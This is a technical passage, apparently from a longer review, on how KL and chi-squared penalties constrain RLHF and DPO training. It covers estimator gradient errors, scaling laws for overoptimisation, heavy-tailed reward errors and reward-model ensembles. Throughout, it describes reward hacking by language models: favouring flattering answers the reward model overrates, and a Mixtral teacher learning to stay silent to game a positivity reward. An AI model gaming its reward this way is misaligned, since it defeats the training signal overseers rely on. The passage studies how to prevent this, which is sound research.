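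Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, $k$ rounds of this at strength β lead to the same target as one round at β/$k$. In the earlier three-action example, two rounds at β = 2 would raise the probability of the mistaken action from 7% to 83%. But in the paper's experiments, resets gave a higher true reward than a lower β, which this theory cannot explain.

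When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, every policy that is always right gets the same average reward, however varied its answers are. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β falls towards zero, the target policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A network that cannot represent this target exactly may learn a quite different distribution. In a toy problem with three correct answers, Dymetman compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and keeps the original variety with one that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective once β is below about 0.06.

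### Direct preference optimisation

The derivation of the optimum also offers a way to skip the reward model, because it ties each response's score to its log-ratio:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the comparisons with the loss

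$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

This is ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset. It needs no reward model and no fresh responses, which makes it much simpler, but it also brings back the offline problem of responses that the data do not cover. Suppose one comparison is the only data for a prompt, and β is 0.1:

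| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.58 |
| Policy B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.58 |

Policy B makes even the preferred response less likely and nearly doubles the probability of responses that nobody compared. It has the same loss as policy A because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. If each response had its own parameter, training would at least raise the probability of the preferred one. In a network with shared parameters, lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of a similar preferred one, and the lost probability moves to other responses. RLHF would sample and score some of those other responses.

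*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss through the reference policy. This constraint is weak when there are few comparisons. If the only label for a pair favours one response, the loss keeps falling as that response becomes more probable relative to the other. To predict that preference with 99% confidence at β = 0.1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must change by a factor of about $10^{20}$ from its value under the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how its policies generalise beyond their data, and what form overoptimisation takes without an explicit reward model.

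### Estimating the divergence from samples

RLHF developers cannot sum over all possible responses to compute the KL divergence either, so they estimate it from the tokens the policy samples. Let ρ be the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its new probability. Three estimators are common, usually under the names that John Schulman gave them in a blog post:

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

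For the answer about Paris they give:

| | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 3.00 | 4.49 | 2.05 |
| Full stop | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Whole response | 4.28 | 4.91 | 2.40 |

The first estimator is the plain log-ratio, which is right on average but noisy. The third adds ρ − 1, which averages zero, so the third is also right on average, and it is never negative and usually varies less. The second, $k_2$, is biased. If "Great" had just one alternative, the true divergence at that token would be 0.90, but $k_2$ would average 1.87.

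*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in another way, by computing the divergence exactly over all possible next tokens at each step of a sampled response instead of using only the sampled token.

### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate and which responses the policy samples, so the full gradient has two parts:

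$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)].$$

Developers who add the estimate to the loss get only the first part, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling. Developers who subtract it from the reward, as a plain number, get only the second. For a single decision, the expected gradients are:

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
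|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | zero | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended |
| $k_3$ | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found errors in how published pseudocode and open-source software compute the gradient of the KL penalty. With the estimator $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With $k_3$, as in the widely used algorithm GRPO, the gradient is that of the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. $k_2$ gives the intended gradient, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

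The reversed divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, so it mainly penalises giving up common responses and does much less to stop the policy from concentrating on a rare one. Tang and Munos show that the best policy then gives each response the probability $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-action example with β = 2, the mistaken action gets a probability of 77%, compared with 7% under the intended penalty. The reversal therefore matters most when a rare response has a badly inflated score, which is the case the penalty should help with.

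Putting $k_3$ in the reward can push a token's probability further from its reference value. Suppose training has cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The token's $k_1$ is −1.61, so a $k_1$ penalty becomes a bonus that helps restore the probability. Its $k_3$ is +2.39, so a $k_3$ penalty lowers the probability further.

In a response with many tokens, an early token affects how far later ones depart from the reference policy. Tang and Munos show that a separate loss for each token misses this effect. A correct update multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. BRAC included its penalty in the backup for a similar reason.

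These mistakes do not always noticeably affect the results. When Tang and Munos trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using $k_3$ in the loss gave similar results to using the correct gradient, probably because the policy stayed close to its reference, where the two divergences nearly agree. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, the difference was clear, and using $k_3$ did little to reduce the intended divergence.

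Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared using the $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimators in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training was often unstable with $k_1$ in the loss and collapsed partly or completely with $k_3$ in the reward. The other two were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%.

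Part of that lead may come from a difference in penalty strength, since the same β does not restrain the model equally in both cases, and lower values of β scored higher in each. The runs also used a program that checked answers as the reward, so they do not test which combination best protects against a faulty reward model.

The gradients above also assume that the current policy produced the samples. Large training runs often use responses from a slightly older policy, and then none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient. When Shah and colleagues tested such delays, the same two combinations remained stable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead pairs the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. This gives the intended gradient for each token when the samples come from the current policy, and generally a smaller error than $k_1$ or $k_3$ when they come from an older one.

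## Whether the penalty stops language models exploiting reward models

Even with the correct gradient, a KL penalty only limits how far a language model moves from its reference policy. The reward model's score can still rise while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Measuring overoptimisation directly is expensive because people would have to judge responses throughout training.

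### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treating its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score.

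They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

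The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and data. The first curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the second at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxy reward models and those trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

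Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They used proximal policy optimisation, which also limits how much the policy changes in each update, so even the runs without a penalty were partly restrained. If the result holds, choosing β is much like choosing when to stop training, and both are hard without access to the true score. A fixed KL limit would not transfer between methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain.

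*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

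Ordinary noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true quality, which must come from errors of another kind. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores 4 points above average is truly 2 points better on average, and one that scores 8 points above average is truly 4 points better. Stronger selection would therefore still raise true quality, though only by half as much as the score.

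### Rare responses with enormous scores

A few responses may have extremely inflated scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose errors above $t$ occur with probability $10/t$ under a new policy that otherwise behaves like the reference policy. These errors alone add at least 10 points to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed error distribution.

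| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL if the old probability was $1/t^3$ | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less KL divergence as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme errors. Replacing the 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, and the divergence still shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues proved that this holds for any heavy-tailed distribution, so the learned reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than the reference policy's, because a policy so close to the reference cannot improve it much.

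They also proved that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and the divergence by 13.35 nats, which is a very small gain for such a large divergence.

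These measurements suggest light tails, but 16,000 samples are unlikely to include a one-in-a-million response, and the search covered only one reward model. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider independence the more doubtful assumption. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's length. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why fine-tuning on imperfect rewards has worked. Capping the reward removes the unlimited gains, but a policy can still exploit errors below the cap.

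### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of conservative Q-learning, grows much faster than the KL divergence as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy. If a response has probability $p$ under the reference policy and a new policy gives it 10% of the time, it adds $0.1\ln(0.1/p)$ to the KL divergence and $0.1^2/p$ to the chi-squared divergence.

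| Reference probability | Added to KL | Added to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 10,000 |

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence grows from about 10,000 to 100 million as the threshold rises, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

The chi-squared divergence also matches how reward errors grow when a policy moves. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response. Reweighting the reference policy's responses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

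$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right]\le\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 5 points and makes no other errors, and the reference policy gives that response once in 10,000 times. The average squared error under the reference policy is then 0.0025. A policy that gives the response 10% of the time has an average error of 0.5, just under the bound of 0.502. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.6 nats, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small error.

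*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this into direct preference optimisation. Its method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio in the loss with the logarithm plus the ratio itself, which amounts to combining the two penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. The combined penalty limits this to a factor of roughly 11. The paper proves that χPO competes with any policy that the comparisons cover well, which is the kind of guarantee that pessimism gives in offline reinforcement learning.

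A small problem illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses 5% of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All other responses are worth 0. The data include neither rare response, and the reward model swaps their values. At β = 0.1, the learned policy gives the worthless rare response 94% of the time under the KL penalty and 26% of the time under the combined penalty.

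Part of that difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. At the best β for each penalty, the average true reward is about 0.34 with KL and 0.37 with the combined penalty, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy.

The experiments show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues trained a summarisation model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. These are win rates in percent:

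| β | Passes through the data | Direct preference optimisation | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

The two methods did about equally well with standard settings, but weak penalties and long training harmed χPO far less. This matters when developers cannot choose settings by measuring true quality.

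Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the same divergence from a different starting point. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ under the reference policy. If each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With $r$ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the divergence is 100 instead, the lower bound is −5, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. Using the bound also requires estimating $r$, which depends on the unknown true reward.

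Their divergence compares *occupancy*, meaning how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the choices made in each state. The two are equivalent for single responses from a language model, but they can differ greatly over many steps. The table gives median true rewards at the best penalty strength. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model's score.

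| | Language model | Simulated glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on choices | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on choices | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on occupancy | – | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | – | −47.6 |

Both penalties kept the language model from collapsing, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between training runs with KL. In the glucose task, where the proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin, penalising occupancy mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Giving a slightly low dose every hour keeps each decision close to the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts out of range. The same problem could arise for language models that act over many steps, since their actions also affect the situations they face later.

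### Reference policies that imitate people

A stronger penalty still depends on a good reference policy. A language model's reference policy usually imitates human writers, and a policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the writers. Suppose careful writers never take some action, but the imitation takes it 0.5% of the time. A policy that matches the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite KL divergence from the writers.

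*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap can make the penalty unreliable even for an ideal imitator. The imitator considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each explanation has a rival that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that maximize reward. The data cannot rule out the rival because they do not include the event.

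If the rival's program were 20 bits longer (the real number would depend on the reward and the event), it would keep about a millionth of the weight. After the event, a policy could then switch to seeking reward and incur a single penalty of about 14 nats. More data help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student, and the teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

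With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent, which led the student to stay silent too. The teacher used most of its allowance at the start, and continuing the silence then added very little KL divergence because the original model also tends to continue a pattern. GPT-3.5 rated the original teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

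Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers (the share corresponding to 10 nats) would respond to a student with repeated silence. The experiment supports the idea that staying close to an imitation of people still allows simple behaviour that people would avoid. It does not confirm the theory's claim that high reward itself makes a behaviour simple, because silence would be simple under any reward.

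Cohen and colleagues propose applying pessimism to the reference policy, which imitates people. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of people's behavior assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

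### Errors in common responses

Even with a perfect reference policy and a strong divergence, a penalty only limits how far the language model moves from the reference policy. It does not correct wrong rewards within that distance.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, an accurate one worth 1 and a flattering one worth 0, and the reward model swaps their values. Always giving the flattering answer has a KL divergence from the reference policy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 1. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.07 and 0.1, while the learned score rises by 0.5. The policy therefore moves almost entirely to the worse answer under either penalty. Any penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent a move to the better answer when the reward model is right.

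### Changing the reward instead

Some methods therefore try to make the reward itself more reliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores by taking the minimum or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, much as value ensembles do. It also tests the plain mean, which a single faulty model can inflate.

Reward ensembles have the same weakness as value ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model.

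Pretraining each reward model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of computation. Even fine-tuning several large reward models takes extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less of both because their members share most of their weights. In one comparison it cites, giving each member a small set of added weights throughout the network worked better than giving it only its own output layer.

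*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead assumes that the learned scores for each prompt may be wrong by a limited total amount. The standard robust approach maximises the policy's lowest possible value, which can be too cautious. The paper's method minimises the largest possible regret, which is the gap in value between the policy and the best one under the same true scores.

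Suppose two responses have scores of 1 and 0.8, and the errors in those scores can total at most 1. Maximising the lowest possible value gives each response half the probability, ignoring their ranking. Minimising the largest possible regret gives 60% to the first and 40% to the second. In training, the regret objective becomes a bonus for responses with high scores and low current probabilities, with no explicit KL penalty.

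In tests, the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation and 0.79 for the standard robust approach. These are peaks during training, and a developer without a gold reward would not know when to stop to get them. The standard approach's low score shows that too much pessimism can reduce gold reward more than overoptimisation does.

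*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the reward model and tries to steer training towards responses that the model scores accurately. If two nearly identical answers have very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective. This penalty favours policies whose score changes little when their parameters change slightly.

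In one experiment, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics from the judgments of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The true reward collapsed as the gradient grew, and regularising the gradient prevented the collapse. The paper also reports that this regularisation outperformed a KL penalty across several tasks. But its theory assumes continuous actions and does not rule out a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong. The flattering answers in the earlier example could form such a region.

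### Training without the penalty on checkable answers

The main reason to stay near the reference policy is weaker when a program can check the answer, because a correct sum is correct however unusual the reasoning behind it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models whose developers dropped the penalty for such tasks. DeepSeek-R1's developers kept it.

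The penalty can also discourage long reasoning. A response of 2,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token has a total log-ratio of 20. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 1 point, which is the typical reward for a correct answer.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable without a penalty, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model finished with 51.5% on a standard test, the same score as its best checkpoint. Lower values of β gave better and steadier results. Some of those comparisons don't test the ordinary penalty, because they used a sharpened reference policy that strongly favours the base model's most likely answers.

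The main argument for keeping the penalty is that it preserves variety in the model's answers. Dymetman points to growing evidence that training on checked answers improves the first attempt but can reduce the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes below the base model's. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems half the time succeeds on 50% of first attempts, but solves almost all the problems when given ten attempts at each. A model that always solves seven of the problems and never the other three succeeds on 70% of first attempts, but still solves only seven with ten attempts at each.

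In theory a small penalty preserves this variety, though a real network may still lose it. The checking program can also measure performance on the task poorly. Many of these rewards include points for correct formatting, so training can improve a policy's formatting instead of its mathematics.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

A fixed penalty can also fail to preserve good answers when the reward is perfectly accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the basic method behind proximal policy optimisation and GRPO. In the paper's example, the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small before it recovers. This *coverage collapse*, as the paper calls it, happens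 even with exact gradients, and with any KL penalty weak enough to let the policy become nearly optimal.

This happens because REINFORCE changes each response's weight in proportion to its current probability. Take three responses with rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0 and probabilities of 1/6, 0.7 and 2/15. The first update raises the second response's weight about three times as much as the first's. The average reward rises, but the best response becomes slightly less likely. As it becomes rarer, its updates shrink further, and training can stall. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy starts to raise the best response's probability only after that probability has collapsed.

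The proposed solution resets the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. A strong penalty then keeps each stage of training short and stable, while the policy can still change a lot over many stages. Huang and colleagues proved that this preserves coverage for a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final layer over fixed features. On a summarisation task, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also found that resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

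Resets remove the fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. This lets the policy reach the best responses if the reward is right, but it also lets the policy keep moving towards overrated responses, one small step at a time, if the reward is wrong.
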